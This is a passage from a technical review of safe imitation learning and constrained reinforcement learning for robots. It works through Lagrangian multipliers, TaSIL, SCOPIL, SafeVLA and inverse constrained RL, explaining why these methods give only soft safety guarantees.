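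Ma and colleagues do not report how large the violations were. Many may have been tiny and physically harmless, so the test is better evidence that policies fail to learn exact boundaries than that they behave dangerously. Not all violations were this minor, though. On a real robot arm that had to guide a ball along a track, π0.5, trained on 50 demonstrations, left the permitted corridor, and it completed four of five runs. The researchers use these results to argue for a constraint layer that keeps every action within the limits.

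### What clean test runs prove

Most policies violate their constraints much less often than these two, but a low rate per step can still make a violation likely over a long period. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, a policy has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in 10,000 steps. A controller that chooses ten actions a second takes that many steps in under 17 minutes.

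Testing can't confirm a rate of zero, but a simple formula gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a number of clean runs. If a policy violates the constraint in a fraction p of runs, the probability of n clean test runs is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence rules out every p for which this probability is below 5 per cent. That leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A thousand runs without a violation therefore show only that the violation rate is below about 0.3 per cent per run. Ma and colleagues used a hundred runs per task, which would give a limit of 3 per cent if all were clean. They used five in their real-robot tests, which would give a limit of 45 per cent.

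To show a failure rate below one in a million, the cart would need about 3 million clean runs, or 41 years at 200 trips a day. Simulation can make this much faster, but then the result holds for the simulator. The calculation also assumes that test conditions match later use and that the policy doesn't change, so if engineers retrain the policy after a failure, the count of clean runs restarts at zero.

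### Better data and better losses

One could reasonably argue that these failures come from crude training methods. Corrective data clearly helps, as the kart race shows, and a better loss can help even without new data. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains the policy to match the demonstrator's derivatives as well as the actions. A derivative describes how the action changes when the state changes slightly, such as how much harder the human would brake if the cart were 10 centimetres closer to the wall. Each recorded state therefore also provides information about nearby states.

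On several simulated robots, behaviour cloning with first derivatives performed nearly as well as standard DAgger, or better, without needing interaction. The demonstrators in these tests were neural networks, whose derivatives a computer can calculate directly. With a human demonstrator, engineers would have to estimate the derivatives from actions in nearby states.

TaSIL also bounds the largest deviation in a run, which is closer to what a hard constraint requires than a bound on the average over steps. The guarantee assumes the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances and the policy network can represent the demonstrator's behaviour. Given enough demonstrations, the policy then stays within a chosen distance of the demonstrator's trajectory throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ. If the demonstrator always keeps more than that distance from the constraint, the policy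 violates it with probability at most δ.

The number of demonstrations needed for this guarantee grows roughly as 1/δ. If 1,000 demonstrations were enough for a failure probability of 1 per cent, a probability of one in a million would require about 10 million demonstrations, and no finite number would be enough for a probability of zero.

Standard TaSIL doesn't use the safety constraint in training, and it assumes that the machine behaves as it did during the demonstrations. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, extend it in both respects. Their loss measures the policy's error under the worst distribution of states within a radius ρ of each recorded state, so training also prepares the policy for disturbances such as wind. They also add a penalty if the predicted next state comes too close to a limit. For a risk level δ and m limits,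 the penalty begins at a distance of

ρ / √(δ/m).

In one test, a simulated drone had to copy a circular flight with a radius of 0.8 while keeping both horizontal coordinates at or below 0.8. The circle touched both limits, so even a slight outward deviation at those points was a violation. Standard TaSIL entered the unsafe region even without disturbances. The extended version followed the circle where there was room and cut inside it near the limits.

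The result is encouraging, but the method still treats safety as a soft constraint because the penalty has a finite weight. The required distance also grows without bound as the accepted risk approaches zero. With two limits, it is 10ρ for a risk of 2 per cent and 100ρ for a risk of 0.02 per cent. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose ρ by experiment because calculating it depends on the policy they are training, so the stated risk level is only as reliable as that choice.

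One result in the TaSIL paper, by Pfrommer and colleagues, involves no probabilities. If the policy's action is close enough to the demonstrator's at every point in a tube of states around the demonstrator's trajectory, the policy is certain to stay inside the tube. If the whole tube satisfies the constraint, so does the policy. But the recordings contain the demonstrator's actions at only finitely many points, mostly along the centre of the tube. To cover the rest, engineers would need to know how sharply the demonstrator's actions can change from one state to the next, and to have recordings dense enough to leave no gaps. The number of recordings needed would grow exponentially with the number of state variables, like the grids used to compute safe sets.

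## What do soft-constraint methods achieve, and what do they leave unresolved?

Safe recordings are not enough to produce a safe policy, so the obvious remedy is to penalize violations during training. If each collision lowers the policy's score, training should move the cart away from the wall. How far it moves depends on the size of the penalty, and soft-constraint methods differ mainly in how they set it.

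### Why a fixed penalty is hard to choose

Suppose the cart earns 1 extra unit of reward whenever it crosses a line near the wall, and 1 crossing in 1,000 ends in a crash. With a penalty of P per crash, crossing is worth 1 − P/1,000 on average, so the best policy keeps crossing unless P exceeds 1,000. If the crash rate is 1 in 10,000, P must exceed 10,000 to deter crossing. The designer doesn't know the crash rate in advance, and it changes during training as the policy gets better at braking.

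The learner also isn't given the odds. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 per crossing, it has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no crash in its first 500 crossings, and until the first crash every crossing brings reward and no penalty. A huge penalty doesn't solve this, because it has no effect until the learner crashes. It can also make the final policy useless. With a penalty of 1,000,000, a crash risk of 1 in 100,000 carries an expected penalty of 10, which outweighs a reward of 9, so the cart may do best by staying far from the wall.

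*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* points out that, in general, there is no straightforward relation between a penalty weight and the resulting policy's cost. Tuning the weights can therefore be as hard as the learning problem itself. It is usually easier to set a cost limit and let the algorithm find the weight.

### How the Lagrangian method finds the weight

Let R(π) be the expected reward of policy π, C(π) its expected cost and d the budget. The *Lagrangian* combines them using a multiplier λ that is never negative:

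L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to minimize L. If the policy is within its budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the full reward R(π). If the policy is over budget, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. The policy that achieves the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward within the budget.

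The Lagrangian method reverses the order. It trains the policy for the current λ, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty, and then adjusts λ to lower L. Since L changes by d − C(π) for each unit of λ, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

In an earlier example, the cart gained x units of reward by stopping x metres closer to the wall and collided with probability x². The best policy for a given λ was x = 1/(2λ). With a budget of 0.01, a step size of 20 and a starting multiplier of 2, the first rounds are:

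| Round | Multiplier | Distance gained | Collision rate | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.25 m | 6.3% | +1.05 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 0.16 m | 2.7% | +0.34 |
| 3 | 3.39 | 0.15 m | 2.2% | +0.24 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 0.14 m | 1.9% | +0.18 |

The multiplier approaches 5, where the collision rate is exactly 1 per cent. But the algorithm raises it only after the policy has collided too often. If the algorithm measures each rate over 1,000 runs, these four rounds contain about 130 collisions. Starting with a high multiplier avoids most of them, but λ then falls until the policy collides in 1 per cent of runs. The method uses the whole collision budget whenever extra risk brings extra reward.

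The multiplier can also oscillate. With a step size of 600 and a starting value of 4, it settles into a cycle between about 4.1 and 7.1, and the collision rate alternates between about 1.5 and 0.5 per cent. The average over all rounds is 1 per cent, as intended, but every second policy exceeds the budget. Real training also adds a delay, because the policy needs many updates to respond to a new multiplier. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe such oscillation as an inherent drawback of the method and say it makes learning unstable.

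Small steps reduce oscillation but make the result depend on the multiplier's starting value. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a vision-language-action model (VLA) this way, uses a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. A batch of runs with an average cost of 0.6 therefore raises the multiplier by only 0.02, and training has 20 to 100 updates. On one simulated task, 58 per cent of runs succeeded without a collision when the multiplier started at 0.2, compared with 38 per cent when it started at 0.1 and 26 per cent when it started at 0.6.

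### What the method solves

Despite these practical difficulties, the Lagrangian method in theory solves the problem it poses. Reversing the order in which the policy and the multiplier are chosen can in general change the optimal value, and the difference is called the *duality gap*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves that the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy stays strictly within the budget.

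The proof relies on mixing any two policies to get a third whose expected reward and expected cost are weighted averages of theirs, with the same weights. The best achievable reward, plotted against the budget, is therefore a curve that never bends upwards. At each point, a straight line can touch the curve without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the right multiplier. Using neural networks weakens this result little. If a network can match any policy to within ε, the share of time it spends in each situation is off by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε.

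The theorem doesn't help with hard constraints because of the same averaging. Suppose a careful policy earns 10 and never collides, while a reckless one earns 12 and collides in 10 per cent of runs. With a collision budget of 1 per cent, the best mixture uses the reckless policy in one run out of ten and earns 10.2. Under the theorem this is an exact solution, even though each reckless run still has a 10 per cent chance of a collision.

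In this example, the correct multiplier is 20. At that value, the careful policy, the reckless policy and the mixture all have the same Lagrangian, so a learner could still return the reckless policy, which exceeds the budget tenfold. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this limitation of weighted rewards by adding the multiplier to the state, so that the policy can change its behaviour as the multiplier changes.

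The theorem also assumes a single model of the dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem in which the budget must hold for a range of possible models, and the duality gap is not zero. The gap closes only when the range shrinks to one model.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

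A better way to control single runs is to let the policy see how much of its budget is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this amount to the state. Without discounting, it starts at z₀ = d and changes by

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t.

They also change the objective so that the policy receives a large penalty instead of its reward once z is negative. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the new problem.

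This helps with the earlier task, in which each step to the left earned 1 and did 1 unit of damage, with a limit of 5. A policy that doesn't observe past damage can only choose left with some fixed probability. If it observes the remaining budget, it can go left while at least 1 unit remains and then stop, which keeps the damage within the limit in every run.

Sootla and colleagues say their approach "moves us closer" to satisfying constraints with probability one, which seems fair. The penalty in a real program is finite, so its size still has to be chosen, and the policy still has to violate the constraint during training to learn what happens. Later work includes *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026). The 2026 paper applies the idea to limits on average cost over an endless run.

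The method suits limits on quantities that build up gradually, such as wear or battery use. It helps much less with collisions. A cart that is not allowed to collide has a remaining budget of zero from the start of the run until it hits the wall, so the budget does not indicate that a collision is approaching.

### Imitating a demonstrator whose constraints are unknown

All these methods need to measure the cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros designed SCOPIL for cases where the learner receives the task reward and safe demonstrations but no costs. It limits how far the policy may depart from the demonstrator instead:

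maximise expected reward + entropy, subject to distance(demonstrator, π) ≤ δ.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions, and rewarding it keeps the policy exploring. In theory, the distance compares how often the policy and the demonstrator visit each state and take each action, but in practice SCOPIL uses the logarithmic loss on the recorded steps. The loss on a step is 0.22 if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

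Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program stores what happened.
2. Two networks update their estimates of the future reward from each action.
3. The policy shifts towards actions with high estimated reward and, with weight λ, towards the demonstrator's actions in the recorded states.
4. The multiplier λ rises if the loss, minus a share of the entropy, is above δ, and otherwise falls.

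The multiplier therefore responds to imitation errors rather than to violations, which SCOPIL never observes. But the unfinished policy still acts throughout training, so it can cause violations.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SCOPIL on a simulated marble maze, in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole. The ball had to stay above a line and outside a circle. They recorded 40 games as demonstrations and compared SCOPIL with two other methods: soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores the constraints, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), which first infers a cost function from the demonstrations. They trained each method ten times and tested it from the same 40 starting positions as the recorded games.

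| Method | Violations per game | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPIL | 0.087 | −13.46 |
| SCOPIL with a fixed multiplier | 0.148 | −13.22 |
| SCOPIL without entropy in the constraint | 0.035 | −13.76 |
| ICRL | 1.54 | −11.88 |
| SAC, no constraints | 1.99 | −11.31 |

SCOPIL had more than 95 per cent fewer violations than SAC, and its reward was modestly lower. Some of the remaining violations were unavoidable, because one of the 40 demonstrations began with the ball already breaking the circle constraint. That accounts for 0.025 violations per game. In a variant where the demonstrator passed the circle on both sides, SCOPIL averaged exactly 0.025, so all of its violations there may have been unavoidable.

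It did much worse with seven circles and two lines, averaging 1.71 violations per game. Violations also increased when the ball started from new positions. The version without entropy in the constraint looks safest in the table, but it often failed to reach the hole from new positions because it had copied the recorded games too closely.

Papadopoulos and Vouros remark that their objective also covers hard constraints if δ is zero. In theory this is nearly right, because a policy at distance zero visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the demonstrator, so it is equally safe. But only one policy meets this condition, which leaves no freedom to improve the reward, and that policy would copy any violations by the demonstrator.

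The practical version of the test is much weaker. It covers only recorded states, and it subtracts part of the entropy from the loss. The maze has nine actions. Suppose a policy chooses the recorded action 90 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other eight. Its loss is 0.105 and its entropy is 0.533. If the entropy has a weight of 0.2, the result is

0.105 − 0.2 × 0.533 ≈ −0.001.

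This policy passes the test with δ = 0, although it departs from the demonstrator in one step out of ten. A tolerance of zero therefore doesn't make SCOPIL's constraint hard, and the SCOPIL paper says that the policy "softly satisfies" the constraints.

SafeQIL, the next method from Papadopoulos and Vouros, deals more directly with states that the demonstrator never visited. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The policy learns mainly from the task reward in familiar states and mainly from a safety reward of ln φ in unfamiliar ones. The safety reward is −0.7 for φ = 0.5 and −4.6 for φ = 0.01. Training also discourages the policy from assigning a higher value to an action in an unfamiliar state than to the demonstrator's action in a similar recorded state. This should lead the policy back to familiar states after a mistake.

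They collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach a goal, circle inside a boundary, press buttons or push a box. The demonstrator had a cost of zero in every task.

| Task | Human reward | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL cost | SAC reward | SAC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.39 | 5.27 | 34.22 | 27.47 | 49.15 |
| Circle | 24.28 | 27.06 | 29.28 | 58.81 | 392.20 |
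| Press buttons | 14.11 | −3.81 | 70.11 | 19.49 | 299.27 |
| Push a box | 7.46 | −0.62 | 57.20 | 1.50 | 245.36 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared with SAC, but in every task its cost was still above 25, the usual budget on this benchmark. It also earned less than half of SAC's reward in the first two tasks and negative reward in the other two. The human was safer in all four tasks and earned more reward in three. Results also varied widely between training runs. On the button task, the standard deviation of the cost over three runs was 73, slightly more than the average cost.

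Other methods had similar difficulties. VICRL, a variant of ICRL, had a cost of only 5.49 on the circling task, with about the same reward as SafeQIL. On the button task, its cost was 34.65, half of SafeQIL's, but its reward was −14.12.

One reason may be that familiarity is a poor proxy for safety. The classifier treats a harmless route as suspect if the human did not take it, while a state just inside a hazard can closely resemble a recorded state just outside it. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that SafeQIL depends on how well the demonstrations cover the task and on a classifier that may be wrong in unfamiliar states.

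### Soft constraints for large pretrained models

If the designers can measure violations, they can train much larger policies to avoid them. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a VLA that controls a mobile robot in simulated homes. They defined five kinds of hazard, such as getting stuck in corners or knocking over fragile objects, and counted each violation as 1. They chose scenes that provoked unsafe behaviour so that training had enough violations to learn from, which is reasonable in a simulator but would be unsafe in a real home.

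The average cost per run, summed over three tasks, fell from 62.8 for the best earlier method to 10.3, a reduction of 84 per cent, while success rates rose slightly. The remaining cost was 0.37 for picking up an object, 1.85 for finding one and 8.08 for doing both. Zhang and colleagues formally require only that the expected cost stays within a budget, so these violations don't contradict their method.

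*SafeDojo* trains the policy in a *world model* rather than on the real robot. The world model is a network that predicts the video that would follow from the robot's actions, and a second network estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. During training, a multiplier limits the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities in a run. Both networks still had to learn what collisions look like, which took 750 simulated collision runs for each group of four tasks.

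On the SafeLIBERO benchmark, where a robot arm handles objects among obstacles, the resulting policy completed 53 per cent of runs without a collision, compared with 45 per cent for SafeVLA's method and 39 per cent for a policy that had only copied collision-free demonstrations. With obstacles in new places, the policy did almost no better than SafeVLA's method, at 49.6 against 49.5 per cent. On real robots, it safely completed 70 per cent of runs, though the number of trials was small.

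The policy completed 64.5 per cent of the simulated tasks, counting runs with collisions, and about one in six of these successes involved a collision. Yet in a separate check of the selected policy on one task, the average predicted cost was 0.10, below the budget of 0.2. *SafeDojo* warns that meeting the budget in the world model doesn't establish that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment.

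In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) object to applying a penalty everywhere because it also makes the policy more cautious where there is no danger. They train a network to estimate the smallest safety margin the robot will have after an action if it then acts as safely as it can. These estimates provide a learned approximation of the safe set. When the estimate is well above zero, the policy learns only from reward. Otherwise, it learns only to increase the margin.

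Tayal and Nambi compared this change with a Lagrangian penalty based on the same network, on a simulated navigation task. The share of runs that reached the goal without a violation rose from 33 to 54 per cent, and the average cost fell from 7.8 to 6.9. They report a 57 per cent lower cost than SafeVLA's method across five tasks, although the reductions in their results table average 47 per cent.

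But violations remained in all five tasks, with average costs from 1.3 to 6.9. Tayal and Nambi describe the lowest as "zero cost", but their table gives 1.3. On that task, a version trained on exact distances to the obstacles still had a cost of 1.13, so better safety labels alone would not have removed the violations. They offer no guarantee beyond their measurements, since the network's estimates contain errors and nothing checks the policy's actions after training.

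*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests SafeVLA's trained policies, points out that a lower cost can mean either that the robot took a safer path or that the run ended before it reached its goal. This is a good reason to prefer the share of runs that are both safe and successful over cost as a measure.

### When the constraints conflict

The methods so far assume that some policy can satisfy all the constraints, but sometimes none can. Suppose a car may brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, for the comfort of its passengers. It is moving at 12 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. To stop in time, it must brake at

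12² / (2 × 12) = 6 metres per second squared.

If a car cannot brake gently enough for its passengers and still avoid a pedestrian, no action meets both constraints, and an ordinary multiplier would keep rising without finding one. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) studies what training should do in such cases. An *augmented* Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared violation to the usual multiplier term. Earlier work shows that when constraints conflict, this method settles on a compromise with the smallest overall violation. The car can then brake a little too hard for the passengers and still hit the pedestrian.

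Andrews and colleagues therefore rank the constraints by giving each its own penalty weight and letting the less important constraint's weight shrink relative to the other's. They prove that training then converges to a policy that satisfies the more important constraint exactly, violates the other as little as possible, and stays as close to the demonstrator as these two conditions allow.

One experiment used a simulated car that had to brake for pedestrians. The demonstrator sometimes braked too gently and collided in 18 per cent of cases. A policy trained only with the acceleration limit collided in 31 per cent, because it couldn't brake hard enough. Giving the acceleration and pedestrian constraints equal weight reduced the collision rate to 14 per cent, and ranking the pedestrian constraint first reduced it to zero.

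This result is impressive for a policy that learned from an unsafe demonstrator, but it isn't a guarantee. The proof assumes a convex problem, and training a neural network is not convex. The pedestrian constraint also applied only to recorded situations, so in new ones the car depended on the network to generalise correctly. Ranking is still useful for hard constraints, because designers who list several should check that they are compatible or decide in advance which takes priority.

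### What remains unresolved

The most serious unresolved problem is safety during training. SCOPIL trained for a million steps, which is about 50,000 games at the finished policy's pace of about 20 steps per game. Even at the final violation rate, that many games would include more than 4,000 violations. These are harmless in a simulated maze, but they rule the method out for a real machine unless something else prevents the harm or training takes place in an accurate simulator or world model.

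The Lagrangian method also leaves execution unprotected. The multiplier only affects how training adjusts the policy's parameters, so it cannot stop the finished policy from applying full throttle in front of the wall. *VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA on this point, because SafeVLA's behaviour at run time depends on the model's probabilistic outputs rather than on explicit physical limits. Collisions can be frequent without such limits. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), the VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in only 19 per cent of SafeLIBERO runs when it had no safety mechanism.

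An explicit limit requires someone to state the constraint, and the methods in this section often replace the constraint with something easier to obtain. SCOPIL and SafeQIL use similarity to the demonstrator, *SafeDojo* uses predicted contact, and ShieldVLA uses another model's safety ratings of camera images. These substitutes reduce violations on average, but a policy can satisfy any of them perfectly and still break the real constraint. For example, *SafeDojo*'s collision labels don't distinguish a light touch from a heavy blow, so its policy could keep predicted contact within budget even if the few remaining contacts are the most harmful ones.

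## Can the constraints be recovered from the demonstrations?

A learner can try to infer an unwritten constraint from the demonstrations instead of using a substitute for it, because demonstrations show what the demonstrator avoided as well as what they did. Suppose a hospital porter always steers a delivery robot to a ward by a 60-metre route, although a 40-metre corridor leads to the same door. If the porter wants to arrive quickly, something in the shorter corridor is probably forbidden.

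*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. It usually assumes that the learner knows the reward, here a quick arrival. Different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, as Liu, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A learner that didn't know the reward could conclude that the porter takes the long route because it has windows.

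### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that demonstrators choose better trajectories more often, but not always. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) has probability

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ avoids C, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by Z(C), the sum of e^R(ξ) over all trajectories that avoid C, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two routes and every 10 metres travelled reduces the reward by 1. With nothing forbidden, the porter takes the long route with probability e^−6 / (e^−4 + e^−6), or 12 per cent. Ten long trips in a row then have a probability of about 6 in 10 billion, compared with 1 if the short corridor is forbidden.

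The most likely constraint is the one that removes the most probability from other trajectories without ruling out any demonstration. Taken literally, this rule forbids everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one small constraint at a time, such as a single state or action, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next addition barely improves the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. After i additions, the chosen constraints provably remove at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best possible set of i constraints.

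Their formula is exact only when actions have predictable effects. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to actions with random effects and estimate how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

Checking every state and action in turn is impractical for a robot with continuous movements. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a network ζ(s, a) to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether an action is permitted in a state. Training alternates between two updates:

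1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. The program raises ζ on steps from the demonstrations and lowers it on steps from the policy's own runs. Where both go equally often, the changes cancel out.

In the hospital, the first policy takes the short corridor, so ζ falls there, which pushes the next policy toward another route. The loop continues until the policy behaves like the demonstrator. An extra term keeps ζ close to 1 where possible, so that the network forbids little.

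Anwar and colleagues aim to infer hard constraints, but they train the policy under a soft one. The cost of a run is 1 minus the product of ζ, the network's output for each step, over all steps, and ζ never reaches 1. If the network gives 0.999 to every step of a safe 1,000-step run, that run has a cost of 0.63. No policy could meet a cost limit of zero, so they set a very small positive limit. The policy also has to enter forbidden places before the network learns to exclude them, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

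### Why the answer is not unique

Suppose the short corridor crosses three cells of floor, A, B and C. The porter's detour shows that at least one of them is forbidden, but not which. Seven sets of forbidden cells could explain it: any one of the three, any two, or all three. The detour also gives no information about cells that lie on neither route. With ten such cells, the number of possible explanations rises to 7 × 2^10, or 7,168.

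More demonstrations help if their destinations differ. If the porter later crosses A and B to reach a storeroom, C must be the forbidden cell.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) counted the sets of forbidden cells that could explain demonstrations on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. There were 2^25 possible sets, or about 34 million. The demonstrated paths eliminated every set that included a cell they crossed. The researchers then listed all shorter paths between the same endpoints and required each to cross at least one forbidden cell.

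| Demonstrations | Sets left, using demonstrated paths only | Sets left, also using shorter paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Two cells remain uncertain. No shorter path crosses only one of them, so no further task can distinguish between the last three sets, which forbid the first cell, the second, or both.

Chou and colleagues also prove that demonstrations can establish with certainty only the outer shell of a forbidden region, at most as thick as the robot's longest step. Any path to a deeper cell crosses the shell, so demonstrators would avoid that path whether or not the deeper cell is forbidden. Knowing the whole shell would be enough to keep a robot out, but demonstrations can leave gaps in it. For example, if demonstrators minimise distance, the cells along a long straight edge can stay uncertain.

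### Two ways to be wrong

An algorithm that has to choose one explanation of the demonstrations can forbid too much or too little. Forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated is safe as long as the robot can comply, but it makes the robot useless for new tasks. It could not deliver to the room next to the ward unless the porter had demonstrated that delivery.

Permitting something that no demonstrator had a reason to try can be fatal. Suppose there is an open stairwell behind the robot's charging station, and the porter always drove the other way. The demonstrations would look the same without the stairwell, so they contain no evidence that an algorithm could use to forbid it. The inferred constraint causes no problems until someone orders a delivery on that side, when the robot could fall down the stairs.

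The usual way to choose a single set of constraints favours the fatal error of missing a real one. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal of ICRL as finding the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. In the corridor, this means forbidding a single cell. If the algorithm forbids A and the real hazard is C, the robot will still take the porter's detour to the ward, but on another errand it may enter C through a side door.

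Both errors occurred when Scobee and Sastry applied their method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle, but it left some of the obstacle's cells permitted and forbade three harmless cells. The missed cells did not matter for the recorded task, because the constraints it had found already made a path through them unlikely. Lowering the threshold for adding constraints would have caught more of the obstacle, but might also have forbidden more harmless cells.

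### Demonstrations of many tasks

Different tasks in the same place often share constraints. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their algorithm trains a separate reward-seeking policy for each task and looks for one constraint that these policies violate and all the demonstrators satisfy. If one demonstrator had no reason to visit a place but another passes through it, the algorithm has no reason to treat that place as forbidden.

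For a single task, they prove that at least one constraint found during training produces a policy that earns at least the demonstrator's reward and whose expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT. T is the number of steps, and ε is a training error that shrinks towards zero. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the extra cost is at most 0.1. The guarantee is soft because it compares averages, and it covers only the demonstrated task.

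Identifying the constraint completely, so that it carries over to any task, takes far more data. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many different demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action. Each demonstrator must be one who could earn a higher reward by violating the constraint, and no demonstrator's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. On a 5-by-5 grid with eight moves, that means 200 demonstrators. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems" and aim to match the demonstrator's safety instead.

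Lindner and co-authors' method needs neither a known reward nor a search for a constraint. Kim and colleagues describe it as treating all undemonstrated behaviour as unsafe and letting the policy only mix demonstrated behaviours. If every demonstrated behaviour stays within a budget, any mixture of them does too. The permitted behaviours therefore form a convex set. The method also works for a hard constraint if the policy reproduces the demonstrated behaviours exactly, because mixing behaviours that never violate the constraint can't produce a violation. But Kim and colleagues object that a policy limited to demonstrated behaviour may do very badly on a new task.

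### Constraints of a known shape

Engineers sometimes know what kind of constraint to expect, but not its exact limits. Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup, and the permitted tilt is a single range of angles around upright. Demonstrators tilted the cup by up to 12 degrees. They could have moved faster by tilting it to 20 degrees at one point, but they never did. The permitted range must then include 12 degrees and exclude 20 degrees and above, while the angles in between remain uncertain.

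*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) applies this reasoning to constraints with many parameters. The algorithm tests a state by assuming it is forbidden and checking whether any parameter values still fit the data. If none do, the state is certainly safe. The reverse test finds states that are certainly forbidden. The rest are uncertain, and a cautious controller can treat them as forbidden.

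Chou and colleagues prove that both regions identified as certain are correct if the assumed shape is right and the demonstrations are optimal. In simulation, seven demonstrations were enough to recover the limits on the position and orientation of a robot arm's hand almost exactly, and two were enough for the limits on a drone's rotation speed.

For more complicated regions, the algorithm combines several boxes. Using too many boxes only leaves more states uncertain, but using too few invalidates the guarantee. In one test, the forbidden region consisted of three boxes, but the algorithm initially used two, so it classified some safe states as certainly forbidden. Chou and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably infer an upper limit on the number of boxes from data alone, because part of the forbidden region may never have affected a demonstration. The hospital's stairwell is an example,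 so someone who knows the building still has to supply the limit.

### Confidence and imperfect demonstrators

An algorithm can report uncertainty instead of choosing one explanation. Liu and colleagues infer a probability distribution over how permissible each action is. Two actions can have the same average permissibility of 0.9 but standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.03, and a designer may want to forbid the first because its estimate is less certain. The later survey also lists a confidence-aware form of ICRL.

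An engineer's confidence level for an inferred constraint is the probability that it covers every real hazard, not the proportion of runs that will be safe. If the level is 95 per cent, there is a 5 per cent chance that the constraint misses a hazard, in which case every robot that uses it will have the same gap.

Imperfect demonstrations can lead an algorithm to miss real constraints or infer false ones. Scobee and Sastry's method needs every demonstration to respect the constraint, so if one porter clips a forbidden cell, the algorithm permits it. If a demonstrator takes a needless detour, the algorithm can infer a hazard that isn't there. Chou and colleagues (2018) allow for such detours by treating a path as certainly unsafe only if it is shorter than the demonstration by more than the demonstrator's inefficiency could explain. If a demonstration may be up to 10 per cent longer than the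 best safe path, a 60-metre route shows only that paths shorter than about 54.5 metres are unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) warns that guarantees are hard to obtain with suboptimal demonstrations.

Some versions of ICRL infer a soft constraint instead, which allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrators. This describes real people better, but the inferred constraint reflects what demonstrators tolerate on average, so it cannot serve as a hard constraint.

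### A constraint tied to one machine

Even perfect inference may not recover the constraint the demonstrator had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that methods like ICRL recover the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those where it has already happened. Control theorists call this larger set, which contains everything outside the safe set, a *backward reachable tube*.

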